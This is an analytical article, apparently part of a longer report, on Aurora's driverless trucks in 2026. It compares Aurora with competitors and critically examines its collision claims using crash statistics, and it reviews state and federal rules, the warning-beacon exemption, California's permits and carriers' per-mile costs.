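In mid-2026, Aurora was behind Kodiak by the strictest test of driverless trucking, an empty cab. Kodiak, which also develops self-driving trucks, had 35 running with no one in the cab at the end of June, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Aurora was still three weeks from launching its own trucks without an observer. Kodiak's trucks work in the Permian Basin, the oil region around Midland and Odessa that Aurora's route crosses.

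Kodiak did not yet run long-haul highway service without people aboard. It planned to start by the end of 2026, after completing a separate safety case. The company measures its progress with a score called the Autonomy Readiness Measure, the same name Aurora uses for its own score. Kodiak's score for long-haul driving rose from 84 percent in February to 93 percent at the end of August, or about 1.5 points a month. At that pace it would reach 100 percent in January or February 2027, so Kodiak had to speed up to launch on time.

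Aurora's score for its Dallas–Houston launch was also 93 percent in January 2024, and it took another 15 months to reach 100. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because each company decides which claims to count and when a claim is complete. Kodiak also had experience running trucks with no one aboard, which Aurora lacked at that stage, and its long-haul system uses the same core design as those trucks. Still, the last few claims can be the hardest to complete. Don Burnette, Kodiak's founder, said the company had identified and scheduled all the remaining work.

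Volvo is both a rival and a customer of Aurora. Its Volvo Autonomous Solutions division sells freight service in trucks that Volvo builds for self-driving and that use Aurora's driving system. Transport Topics reported that the division began hauling for the logistics company DSV between Aurora's terminals in Dallas and Houston in May 2026. In June it added AVI-SPL, a technology company. In October, FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Volvo and its partners were launching service in Texas. These trucks presumably had safety operators, since Volvo planned no driverless operations before 2027. It expected to have more than 300 driverless trucks by the end of 2027.

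Aurora's competitor Plus was at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Plus and the truck maker Traton were still planning to define the routes and operating conditions for a self-driving truck service in the US, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. Traton also owns International, which makes Aurora's new trucks.

| Trucks | Who was aboard in summer 2026 | Next step planned |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora's Internationals | Nobody behind the wheel, sometimes a specialist in the back | More than 200 trucks by the end of 2026 |
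| Aurora's driverless Peterbilts | An observer in the driver's seat | Retirement by the end of 2026 |
| Kodiak, Permian Basin | Nobody in the cab | Long-haul highway service by the end of 2026 |
| Volvo, Dallas–Houston | Presumably a safety operator | Driverless service in early 2027 |

Kodiak operated more trucks with no one inside than Aurora did that summer, but Aurora had the longer highway network. If Kodiak launched its long-haul service on schedule, Aurora's lead on the highway would depend less on the length of its validated lanes and more on how often it could run trucks on them with no one inside.

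## The crash record and how much it can show

When Aurora announced the Phoenix lane in February 2026, it claimed "a perfect safety record with zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions" over 250,000 driverless miles. It had used almost the same words in October 2025, at 100,000 miles. On the July 2026 investor call, Urmson repeated the claim, this time covering the nearly 440,000 driverless miles completed by the end of June.

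Zero attributed collisions is a weaker claim than zero collisions. If a car runs into the back of a truck that has stopped for traffic, the truck has had a collision, but Aurora would presumably attribute it to the car's driver. In its February release, Aurora doesn't define "attributed" or say who decides. The trucks may have had several collisions that Aurora blamed on other people, or none. Rallies' *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles* reported that the trucks had driven the distance "without any incidents", which is more than Aurora had claimed.

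The claim also covers only driverless miles, so a collision on a supervised haul would not count against it. Supervised hauls make up most of Aurora's commercial mileage.

### Who hits whom

Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report certain crashes. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had a listed outcome, such as a death, a trip to the hospital or an inflated air bag.

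In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) analyzed 1,493 crashes from these reports, covering July 2021 through June 2025. In rear-end crashes involving an automated car or other light vehicle, the other vehicle ran into the automated one 97 percent of the time. The same was true of 94 percent of sideswipes between vehicles traveling in the same direction. In about 60 percent of the crashes with the system engaged, the automated vehicle was stopped. If a company's trucks followed this pattern, it could have many collisions and attribute hardly any of them to its own system.

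Trucks may not follow this pattern. The average speed limit where these crashes happened was 30 miles per hour, and only 37 of the 1,493 crashes involved heavy vehicles. Wiacek did not break those 37 down by company.

A vehicle can also help cause a crash in which another vehicle hits it. If a truck brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind runs into it, the car's driver was probably following too closely, but a human trucker might have driven over the bag. Deciding which collisions to attribute to the system therefore takes judgment, and Aurora makes that judgment about its own product. It would be better for Aurora to publish a short description of every collision and let others decide. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), which concerns the barriers to and opportunities for getting self-driving companies to share such data, treats their reluctance as a problem of the whole industry.

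NHTSA publishes the individual reports as spreadsheets, but they are a poor basis for ranking companies. NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* warns that the reports may be incomplete or unverified, and that a company's access to crash data can affect what it reports. Espeland (2026) used the same reports in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, cautioned that the results were descriptive, and made no claims about safety.

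### Two collisions with a driver aboard

Aurora has described two collisions involving its trucks, both with a licensed driver at the wheel. Aurora's *Detecting and responding to a sideswipe* reports that the system recognized the collision immediately and that the safety operator then took control, slowed down and pulled over. Aurora reported the collision to police, partners and regulators. It says that without an operator, the truck would have pulled over by itself while command center staff called for help.

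The second collision, which Urmson described to investors, happened in Fort Worth in July 2026. An experienced operator was driving an Aurora truck on a frontage road with the system switched off. The truck entered an intersection on a light that had been green for more than 25 seconds, and another vehicle ran the red light and collided with it. Both vehicles had significant damage, but neither side reported serious injuries.

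This collision doesn't affect Aurora's record, because a person was driving and the other driver ran the light. The federal reporting rule would not have covered it if the system had been off for at least 30 seconds.

Urmson told the story to argue that the Aurora Driver would have done better. Aurora's engineers concluded from the truck's sensor logs and a simulation that the system detected the other vehicle nearly six seconds before the collision and would have slowed enough to avoid it.

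The system could not have predicted for all of those six seconds that the vehicle would run the light. If the vehicle was traveling at 40 miles per hour, it was about 350 feet away six seconds before the collision, and a driver who brakes gently for a red light at that speed starts about 160 feet away. For the first three seconds, it would have looked like any vehicle that was about to stop. The remaining three seconds were probably still enough to avoid the collision, since the truck only had to arrive a little later. Aurora's conclusion is plausible, but it concerns one collision that the company chose to present.

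### Three divided by the mileage

A short record without crashes is weak evidence because crashes are rare, even among human drivers. Suppose a truck crashes at an average rate of λ per mile and each crash is independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without a crash is

P(no crashes) = e^(−λn).

This chance falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without a crash, statisticians can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its true rate is below about

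3 / n.

For 250,000 miles, the upper limit on the crash rate is 12 crashes per million miles, and for 440,000 miles it is 6.8. Aurora's driverless mileage has grown since June, but even a million miles without a crash would lower the limit only to 3.

Aurora's 440,000 miles are too few to rule out a crash rate more than four times that of large trucks in the United States. Those trucks drive about 330 billion miles a year and are involved in about half a million police-recorded crashes, or 1.5 per million miles. The average human driver's rate is similar, at 1.86 crashes per million miles according to *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on simulated traffic.

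An ordinary fleet of human-driven trucks would average 0.66 police-reported crashes in 440,000 miles. Its chance of having none is e^(−0.66), or 52 percent. Aurora's claim is easier to meet than having no crashes at all, because it leaves out crashes that the company attributes to others. If truckers cause half of the crashes they are in, an ordinary fleet would have a 72 percent chance of matching Aurora's record.

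Urmson said the operator in the Fort Worth collision had driven trucks for more than two million miles with a spotless safety record, over four times as far as Aurora's whole driverless fleet had gone. Aurora presumably picks its operators for such records, so this one is better than average. But 440,000 clean miles would not be enough to show that a human trucker was unusually safe.

### How far 200 trucks would have to drive

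The same formula gives the distance a fleet must drive without a crash to show that it is at least as safe as human truckers. That distance depends on the kind of crash.

Deaths are the rarest crash outcome, so measuring their rate takes the most miles. Large-truck crashes killed 5,900 people in 2022, according to NHTSA figures cited by Aurora (2026). Over 330 billion miles, that is about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate for all vehicles was 1.34 that year, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). More than 100,000 truck crashes a year injure someone, which is at least 0.3 injury crashes per million miles.

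The last column of the table assumes 200 trucks that each drive 200,000 miles a year, or 40 million miles in total. That pace is ambitious, but Aurora's busiest truck drove nearly 18,000 miles in one month of 2025. Aurora (2025) said this showed it could run trucks at twice the industry's average annual mileage.

| Outcome | Approximate rate for human-driven trucks | Miles needed without one | Time for 200 trucks |
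|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 1.5 per million miles | 2 million | 18 days |
| Injury crash | 0.3 per million miles | 10 million | 3 months |
| Death | 1.8 per 100 million miles | 167 million | just over 4 years |

If Aurora reaches its target of 200 trucks, it could learn a lot about minor crashes within a few months, but it would take years to learn anything definite about deaths, which matter most.

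These distances are also minimums, because each crash increases the distance required. Other drivers will sometimes hit even a truck that drives perfectly, so no fleet will go far without a police-reported crash. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the fleet needs 264 million miles, or more than six and a half years. A system that cut the death rate in half would still have only a 22 percent chance of covering the first 167 million miles without a death.

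The human crash rates in the table include city streets and country roads. Aurora's trucks spend nearly all of the trip on I-20 and I-10, and interstates have fewer crashes per mile, so the trucks should be compared with a lower human rate. Showing that they match a lower rate takes more miles. A count of only the collisions attributed to the Aurora Driver should also be compared with only the crashes that truckers cause. If truckers cause half of the crashes in the human rates, every distance in the table doubles.

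### Testing without the miles

Aurora's best reply is that mileage can't be the only evidence. If a company needed 167 million miles to show that its trucks were safe enough for the road, it would have to drive them there for years before it had permission. Engineers can simulate in an afternoon a danger that a truck might meet once in a decade. Aviation and nuclear power also rely on analysis and testing, because waiting for accidents to reveal the accident rate would be too dangerous.

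Aurora's most striking evidence of this kind comes from re-creating 29 fatal crashes from the Dallas–Houston route in simulation, where its system prevented all of them. In one case from Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions*, the simulated truck recognized the danger from far away and stopped before reaching the other truck. The engineers then varied speeds and positions to test whether the system also handled similar crashes.

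The formula used for miles also works roughly for tests. Three divided by 29 is about 10 percent, so even if the 29 were a random sample of fatal crashes, the system could fail to prevent about one in ten.

A bigger problem is that Aurora built the scenes from police reports. Aurora said in a disclaimer in an earlier post, also called *Preventing Fatal Collisions*, that it varied the details and that a simulation may differ from the original crash. Police reports also contain no lidar or camera data, so Aurora had to assume what its sensors would have detected. The Fort Worth collision is better evidence in this respect because the truck recorded it.

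A system can prevent every crash on the list and still not be ready to drive without a person. Aurora published the perfect result in December 2023, but ten months later Urmson postponed the launch because the system still had trouble with some surface streets and highway construction.

*TeraSim* argues more generally that simulators built on predefined scenes struggle to estimate how often a vehicle will crash on real roads. Aurora ran more than four million tests on its February software, but nobody can turn that number into crashes per mile without knowing how often each tested situation occurs. A truck that fails only one of a million tests could still crash every week if the failure involves a common type of merge, but the failure would hardly matter if it involved something as rare as a falling meteorite.

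An alternative is to simulate ordinary traffic continuously and count the crashes, as *TeraSim* does. It tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes. The module crashed about 4 times per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The test shows that simulation can produce a crash rate that can be compared with that of human drivers, but it doesn't indicate how Aurora's trucks would do. Such a rate is only as realistic as the simulated traffic, and this test skipped perception by giving the software the exact positions of everything around it.

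Some dangers are so unusual that neither road miles nor prepared test scenarios are likely to cover them well. *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (2026), which argues for human-led convoys of automated trucks, cites news reports of two deaths, one on I-80 after a wheel fell off a semi and one in a wrong-way crash on I-87. Aurora can now add both situations to its tests, but the next unusual crash may be one that nobody has anticipated.

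The safety case is supposed to bring this evidence together. Aurora wrote and approved its own. The company's safety report, which runs 75 pages according to FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut*, is what NHTSA calls a "Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment". Aurora wrote it to show how it addresses 12 safety elements the agency listed. Aurora's engineers know the system best, so it makes sense for them to write the first assessment, but they also work for a company that had repeatedly postponed its launch and needed revenue. An outside reviewer with access to the failed tests and the accepted risks could correct for that pressure, but Aurora has not published such a review.

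### New trucks, old record

Aurora reports a single record for a system it keeps changing. The first 100,000 driverless miles were all on the Dallas–Houston route, because the El Paso lane opened later in October 2025. Aurora did not approve the trucks for rain until February 2026, so the first 250,000 miles don't show how they drive in it. At most about 190,000 miles came after the February release, an unknown share of them on the way to Phoenix. Taken alone, 190,000 miles without a crash give an upper limit of about 16 crashes per million miles.

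The second-generation trucks, whose launch FleetOwner reported in July 2026, had driven none of the 440,000 miles. Their hardware, software and base vehicle are all new. They also run without an observer, while almost all of the earlier miles were driven with one on board who could have reached the brake.

Miles driven before a software update are still evidence about the updated trucks, because much of the software carries over and some updates only fix known faults. But an update can also introduce a new fault, so counting every old mile in full would be too generous. If each of the 440,000 miles counted as half a mile for the new trucks, the upper limit on their crash rate would double to about 14 per million miles. Half is an arbitrary choice, and Aurora would have to publish much more about what it changed before anyone could defend a better one.

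Insurers face the same difficulty when they price coverage for a fleet that has moved to new roads or weather. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses this problem.

### What Waymo's robotaxis can show

The best evidence that a driverless vehicle can be safer than a human driver comes from Waymo's robotaxis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two studies by Kusano and colleagues. The first covered 7.1 million miles with no one in the driver's seat. Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80 percent below the human benchmark, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55 percent below. The second study covered 56.7 million miles, almost 130 times Aurora's driverless total in June, and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in crashes between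 vehicles at intersections.

Insurance claims give a similar result. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Compared with newer cars that have modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. The claims data are useful support because insurers decide independently which claims to pay, while crash reports come from the company.

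These results are strong evidence that software can drive more safely than a person, but much weaker evidence that Aurora's software does. They come from another company's system, and its largest improvement was at intersections, which an interstate doesn't have. A loaded 40-ton truck at 65 miles per hour carries about 75 times as much kinetic energy as a 5,000-pound car at 30, so the same mistake does far more damage. A robotaxi that can't handle a situation can often stop where it is, but a truck that stops in a lane of I-10 endangers everyone behind it.

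Waymo's single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell significantly. This result may carry over to trucks better than the others, because such crashes include a trucker drifting off the road at night.

Researchers can't yet do the same for trucks. Studies of crash rates need the operator's mileage, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* points out, so they cover only the companies that publish it. That paper instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage but gives no crash rate. Even the mix would be hard to study for trucks, because there were only 37 heavy-vehicle crashes in four years. Aurora publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders could calculate a crash rate for its trucks if they had a full list of collisions and the trucks had driven enough miles.

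### Tired drivers

A computer doesn't get sleepy, which is the most obvious reason to expect it to be safer than a person on a 15-hour route. How much safer depends on how many crashes fatigue causes, which is hard to measure because there is no breath test for tiredness. The National Academies report on driver fatigue roughly estimated that 10 to 20 percent of fatal truck and bus crashes might involve a tired driver.

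Applied to the 5,900 deaths in 2022, that range gives about 590 to 1,180 deaths a year. Eliminating driver fatigue by automating every truck in the country would prevent at most that many, because some of those crashes would have happened even if the driver had been awake, and in others a second mistake, such as speeding, mattered more.

Aurora points out that 37 percent of fatal crashes involving large trucks happen at night, and blames low visibility and fatigue. The figure doesn't separate the two causes, so it supports the case for long-range lidar at least as well as the case against tired drivers. Working out how dangerous night driving is per mile also requires the share of truck miles driven at night. If that share were 25 percent, for example, the fatal crash rate would be about 1.8 times as high at night as by day. Drunk drivers are also more common at night, and constant monitoring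 of the road can prevent only some of the crashes they cause.

Suppose the Aurora Driver drove just as well as a rested trucker, and that eliminating fatigue prevented 15 percent of deaths. That improvement would be worthwhile but almost impossible to see in the crash record. At the human rate, 6.7 billion miles of driving would be expected to result in 120 deaths, and the Aurora Driver would reduce that by 18. Chance alone commonly moves a total of that size by 11 in either direction, so the difference would only begin to stand out at about that mileage, which 200 trucks would take more than 160 years to drive.

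Investigators could learn more, and sooner, from single-vehicle crashes in which a truck drifts out of its lane on an empty road. Tired drivers have these crashes, but an Aurora Driver that is working properly should almost never have one. A few of them in the first 40 million miles would be a clear warning, whatever the total number of crashes.

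## The law along the route, in Washington and in California

A truck going from Fort Worth to Phoenix travels roughly 600 miles in Texas, 165 in New Mexico and 240 in Arizona. Each state decides whether a vehicle may use its roads with nobody aboard, while the federal government regulates the truck's equipment and the carriers and drivers that haul freight between states. Aurora therefore needs all three states and the federal government to allow, or at least not prohibit, its driverless trucks on the route.

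### Texas asks for a statement, not a test

Texas allowed vehicles to drive themselves without a licensed person aboard well before Aurora's launch, and did not require companies to get a state permit. In 2021 the legislature also exempted vehicles built only for self-driving from state equipment rules meant to serve human drivers, according to TxDOT's *Current Texas laws*.

Senate Bill 2807, which the legislature passed in 2025, added a permit. Most of the bill is about driverless vehicles, but the sponsor's statement of purpose in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) discusses whether lane-departure warnings and similar equipment turn a carrier's contractors into employees, and doesn't mention driverless vehicles.

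On May 28, 2026, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) began enforcing a requirement that companies have a permit to carry goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. Aurora kept hauling driverless freight after that date, so it presumably has a permit. Its supervised hauls probably don't need one, because a safety operator is a human driver.

TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists what a company must file. Besides its contact details, it acknowledges in writing that each vehicle

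- can obey traffic law
- has a recording device
- has a driving system that complies with federal law
- can reach a safe stop if that system fails
- is registered and titled in Texas
- carries the required insurance.

The company also certifies that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan for how police, firefighters and ambulance crews should deal with the vehicle. The authorization is free and never expires, but the company must report important changes within 30 days.

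TxDMV has to approve any application that meets these requirements. It doesn't ask for a safety case, test results or a crash record. The authorization helps the state keep track of who is running driverless trucks, but it is not independent evidence that Aurora's trucks are safe.

The department has more power once something goes wrong, but it must act slowly. If it finds that a truck is unsafe and endangers the public, it must first notify the company and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the company doesn't fix it, the department issues a decision. The company then has 10 days to request a review, which can take another 10, and a suspension takes effect only after that. Yet the department can suspend an authorization immediately if the company fails to update its paperwork. The safety suspension should be the faster of the two, particularly for a software fault, which could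 affect every truck running the same version.

Police can still act on the road, as they would with any other truck.

### Tickets and crashes

When the Aurora Driver is engaged in Texas, the system is legally the operator, but the ticket for a traffic violation goes to the company that holds the authorization. For a truck that Aurora owns and runs, that is presumably Aurora. If a carrier owns the truck and pays Aurora only for the driving, the ticket goes to whichever of them holds the authorization. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), a handout for police, however, describes the operator as whoever "causes the Automated Driving System to engage".

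A ticket doesn't determine who pays for an injury. The bill requires insurance but doesn't assign liability for crashes, so courts would presumably apply ordinary negligence and product liability law. The insurance only has to meet the existing legal minimum, which is $750,000 for most interstate freight, and a serious truck crash can easily cost more.

After a collision, the truck or someone acting for it must meet the same legal duties as a human driver, including stopping, giving information and helping the injured. The Aurora Driver can stop the truck and command center staff can call an ambulance, but no one is aboard to give first aid.

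An officer who stops a driverless truck can check its authorization on a state website and report dangerous driving to TxDMV. The public can also complain, through a process announced in TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). But the department is unlikely to act against a company unless the driving has caused serious injury or probably would. An officer might ticket a truck that blocked an exit for an hour, but Aurora would probably keep its authorization.

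### New Mexico and Arizona

Arizona's governor permitted driverless vehicles by executive order in 2018, and the legislature wrote this into law in 2021. A company that runs them must file a plan for dealing with police and a statement, similar to the one in Texas, covering traffic law, safe stops, registration and insurance. When the automated system is engaged, it counts as the driver under traffic law, and police can cite the company. In December 2021, a TuSimple truck drove from Tucson toward Phoenix with no one aboard.

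New Mexico passed its own law on autonomous vehicles, House Bill 270, the same year. The law also covers platoons of electronically linked trucks that follow one another closely.

New Mexico has the shortest stretch of the route, but a rule there could disrupt the whole lane. If the state required a person aboard, Aurora would have to put someone on each truck around El Paso for about two and a half hours, then collect them near the Arizona line. Sending that person the whole way would probably be simpler.

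### Federal rules written for a person

Most federal trucking rules were written for trucks with human drivers. In 2018 guidance, the US Department of Transportation took the view that rules specific to people, such as those on licensing, drug tests and hours of service, do not apply to a truck that needs no human driver. FMCSA has not yet turned that interpretation into detailed regulations, so driverless trucks operate largely on the basis of the guidance.

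| Federal rule | What it requires of a human driver | With nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of service | Stop driving after 11 hours | No driver whose hours the rule can limit |
| Commercial license | Pass skills and knowledge tests | No license for the system |
| Cargo checks | Examine the load during the trip | No one to do it, but many sealed trailers are exempt |
| Warning triangles | Place them on the road after a breakdown | Beacons on the cab, under an exemption |

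The first two rules cause little trouble when the cab is empty. Overdrive reported in February 2026 that, according to the inspectors' alliance's explanation, Aurora's trucks would be outside the hours limits when they run without an observer. It is less clear whether any of these rules should cover Aurora's remote specialists, who advise trucks but can't steer them. In 2023, FMCSA asked for comments on the qualifications of such workers. Aurora requires them to have only an ordinary driver's license, so if FMCSA decided they needed a trucker's license, Aurora would have to retrain or replace some of them.

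Cargo checks are a more practical problem. A driver must examine the load within the first 50 miles and then at least every 150 miles or three hours, whichever comes first. That makes seven checks on the way to Phoenix. The rule exempts a driver who has orders not to open a sealed trailer, which helps with the dry vans and refrigerated trailers Aurora usually pulls but not with flatbeds, whose straps can work loose.

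Drivers also have to stop for roadside inspections. In 2022 the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance adopted an alternative for driverless trucks, in which specially trained staff inspect the truck more thoroughly before departure. The truck then transmits the result to officers along the route, who let it pass unless they see an obvious hazard. This suits a nonstop service well, but it also means that a carrier employee may be the last person to inspect the brakes for 1,000 miles.

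### The fight over warning triangles

The rule on breakdowns caused Aurora the most trouble, because a truck with no one aboard can't set out warning devices. A trucker who stops on the shoulder of a divided highway has 10 minutes to put out three reflective triangles or similar devices, the farthest 200 feet behind the truck. A car traveling at 65 miles per hour passes that triangle about two seconds before it reaches the trailer.

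Waymo and Aurora asked for a five-year exemption to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, and FMCSA (2023) published their request that March. They needed the exemption because the rules specify where warning devices go and which kinds are allowed, and require the lamps to stay lit without flashing.

FMCSA (2024) refused the request in December, long after Waymo had left trucking. Its main concern was that a driver approaching from behind might see the back of the trailer before the beacons at the front. The companies argued that the lights were visible from the rear, but the agency found the evidence inconclusive, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*. The request was also very broad, covering other companies and "any configuration of similar effectiveness", which could have included untested lights.

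Aurora challenged the refusal in court and launched its trucks in April 2025 with the dispute unresolved. Its first driverless hauls took place while the triangle rule was in force, so Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) overstated the rule's effect in calling it a "de facto ban" on autonomous trucking. But someone had to be able to reach a stopped truck within 10 minutes. On the 200 miles to Houston, a company could arrange that by paying staff to follow or wait nearby. In the New Mexico desert, keeping a person in the cab would be much easier.

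On October 9, 2025, FMCSA gave Aurora a waiver to use the beacons. Other companies with Level 4 trucks could begin using them too, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025). The agency can waive a rule for only three months at a time. FMCSA's *Cover Letter to Aurora Operations Inc* (2026) granted another waiver for the spring, subject to conditions, and its *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026) extended the relief from July 10 to October 9. Aurora removed its observer in July under a waiver due to expire 11 weeks later.

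Aurora had already applied for something longer, a five-year exemption that other companies with Level 4 trucks could also use. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) invited comments on the request in April, and CDLLife (2026) gave the deadline as May 15. Aurora reported having 109 heavy trucks and projected a fleet of thousands within five years, according to CCJ (2026). Only about 25 were operating in July, so most of the 109 were presumably test vehicles, spares or trucks still being fitted out. The company also suggested letting human truckers use the beacons, which is a good idea if the lights work, because setting out triangles means walking along a highway.

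FMCSA granted the exemption on October 7, 2026, and it runs for five years. Autonomous trucking companies welcomed it and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association questioned its safety, as Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, reported. Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, set out the conditions. The beacons must

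- flash amber light both forward and backward
- meet brightness standards and have backup power
- come on within five minutes, half the time a driver has to place triangles
- run together with the hazard lights for as long as the truck is stopped.

The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials under the exemption. Companies must also file annual reports and notify FMCSA within five days of certain crashes in which the beacons were on or should have been.

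It is hard to tell how much of this reversal came from better evidence. Cruz reported that the agency relied on Aurora's earlier studies and test data and on the new conditions. Those conditions address the complaint that the first request was too vague. A new administration that favored driverless trucks had also taken office in between.

The conditions do less to reduce the danger of stopping near hills and bends, which opponents raised in their comments. There, a trucker may place a triangle as much as 500 feet back, where approaching drivers can see it before they see the truck, but a light on the cab is hidden until the truck comes into view. Aurora's preference for stopping on frontage roads reduces this danger, but a truck with a failed computer can't always reach one. If FMCSA publishes the crash reports, they should eventually show whether the opponents were right.

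### The rules Washington has yet to write

The exemption covers one rule and lasts until 2031. FMCSA missed its August 2026 target for proposing broader regulations on how companies should operate, inspect, repair and maintain automated trucks, and is still drafting them. On September 3 the Department of Transportation published a strategy for automated vehicles through fiscal 2030 that includes this work and plans for freight corridors across state lines. Lockridge (2026) pointed out in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* that the strategy itself changes no regulations.

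In October, NHTSA, which sets standards for how manufacturers build vehicles, made its own proposal to allow blue-green lights that identify a vehicle driving itself and to drop requirements for manual controls that such a vehicle doesn't need (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*). The lights could help a police officer who can't tell from outside whether the person in the seat is driving. The change to manual controls matters less to Aurora for now because its International trucks are ordinary tractors with a steering wheel and pedals.

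Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act in July 2025. The bill would let Level 4 and Level 5 trucks haul freight between states with nobody aboard, exempt them from rules meant for human drivers, and allow warning beacons in place of warning triangles. It would also direct the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to update its regulations and override conflicting state laws.

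The bill would change little right away on the Fort Worth–Phoenix lane, since the trucks already run there. Its main benefit to Aurora would be permanence. The same agency refused the beacons in December 2024 and allowed them less than ten months later, and a future administration could change course again. An act of Congress would be much harder for it to undo than an interpretation or a waiver.

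The provision on state laws would matter most in California.

### California still wants a driver

Interstate 10 continues about 370 miles west from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Los Angeles and neighboring Long Beach have the busiest container ports in the country. Werner's corridor from Atlanta ends there, so a driverless network that stops in Arizona does not reach the corridor's western end.

Aurora can offer most of the time saving on loads to Los Angeles without California's permission, but the carrier has to find and pay a driver for the stretch from Phoenix. One person can legally drive that stretch in about five and a half hours, well within a shift. If a driverless truck took 15 hours to reach Phoenix and a rested driver was waiting there, the load would reach Los Angeles in about 20.5 hours, plus the handover time. A solo driver going the whole way at the same speed would need about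 31 hours, including a 10-hour rest.

Until 2026, California did not allow companies even to test autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds on public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles lifted that ban on April 28 and issued the first permits to Aurora and Kodiak in August, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). By then Kodiak had a handful of trucks on the road, mostly around its office in Mountain View. Its founder, Don Burnette, called the new regulations "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

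The permits allow little so far. A safety driver must stay behind the wheel, so Aurora can't use its permit to extend the driverless Phoenix service. Permit holders also can't test trucks on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, except on a direct route between destinations. That exception could matter for deliveries, because the last street before a warehouse may well have such a limit.

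On August 5, before the state had issued either permit, Teamsters California, a union that represents truck drivers, filed a writ petition in Alameda Superior Court. A writ petition is a request for a court to correct an agency's action, and the union wants the judge to repeal the regulations entirely. The union fears for its members' jobs, but its legal argument is about procedure. It contends that the department evaded requirements to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks, and failed to properly weigh the danger to other road users.

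The first part of that argument has a clear basis in state law. California agencies must assess the economic impact of new regulations, and must do a more detailed study of any regulation expected to have an impact of more than $50 million in a year. The dispute could then be about what the department should have counted. A study limited to testing might find a small effect, because testing with a safety driver aboard puts hardly anyone out of work. The effect would be much larger if the study included the driverless service that the tests are meant to lead to.

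The department issued the permits within days of the filing, so the lawsuit did not prevent testing from starting. If the union wins on procedural grounds, the department could carry out the missing study and adopt similar rules again. That would delay driverless trucks in California, perhaps by years, without settling whether the state should allow them.

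## What longer runs mean for carriers' costs and drivers' jobs

A carrier makes payments on a truck every month but earns money from it only when it moves freight. When a solo driver hauls a load from Fort Worth to Phoenix, the truck sits parked in New Mexico for ten hours while the driver sleeps. Aurora tells carriers that its trucks can keep driving during those hours and that its system costs less per mile than a driver.

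The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research organization, surveys carriers' costs every year. In July, ATRI (2026) announced that running a truck cost an average of $2.336 per mile in 2025, the most in the survey's history. The driver accounted for $1.028 of that, or 44 percent, according to Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025*. The equipment, repair, tire and insurance costs below come from ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026).

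| Cost | Per mile, 2025 | Does it fall if the truck drives more? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's wages and benefits | $1.028 | No |
| Fuel | $0.482 | No |
| Truck and trailer | $0.404 | Partly |
| Repair and maintenance | $0.215 | No |
| Insurance premiums | $0.106 | Perhaps |
| Tires | $0.050 | No |
| Tolls and other costs | $0.051 | No |

Driving a truck more miles each year lowers only the equipment cost per mile. The truck itself costs 28.3 cents per mile, or about $24,300 a year at the 2025 average of 85,991 miles. If it drove 200,000 miles a year for the same yearly payment, the cost would fall to about 12 cents per mile, a saving of 16 cents. But the truck would also wear out sooner. If it lasts a million miles either way, the carrier pays the same purchase price per mile and replaces the truck earlier. Trucks lose value with both age and mileage, so the real saving is somewhere between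 zero and 16 cents per mile.

A carrier also gains little by hauling more freight at today's margins. Truckload carriers, which fill a trailer with one customer's freight, had operating margins below 1 percent in 2025. At a cost of $2.336 per mile, that is at most about 2.4 cents of profit per mile, or roughly $2,000 per truck per year. Doubling the miles at the same margin would add another $2,000. To earn much more from a driverless truck, a carrier has to reduce its cost per mile, and the driver is the largest cost.

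### Why trucks stand still

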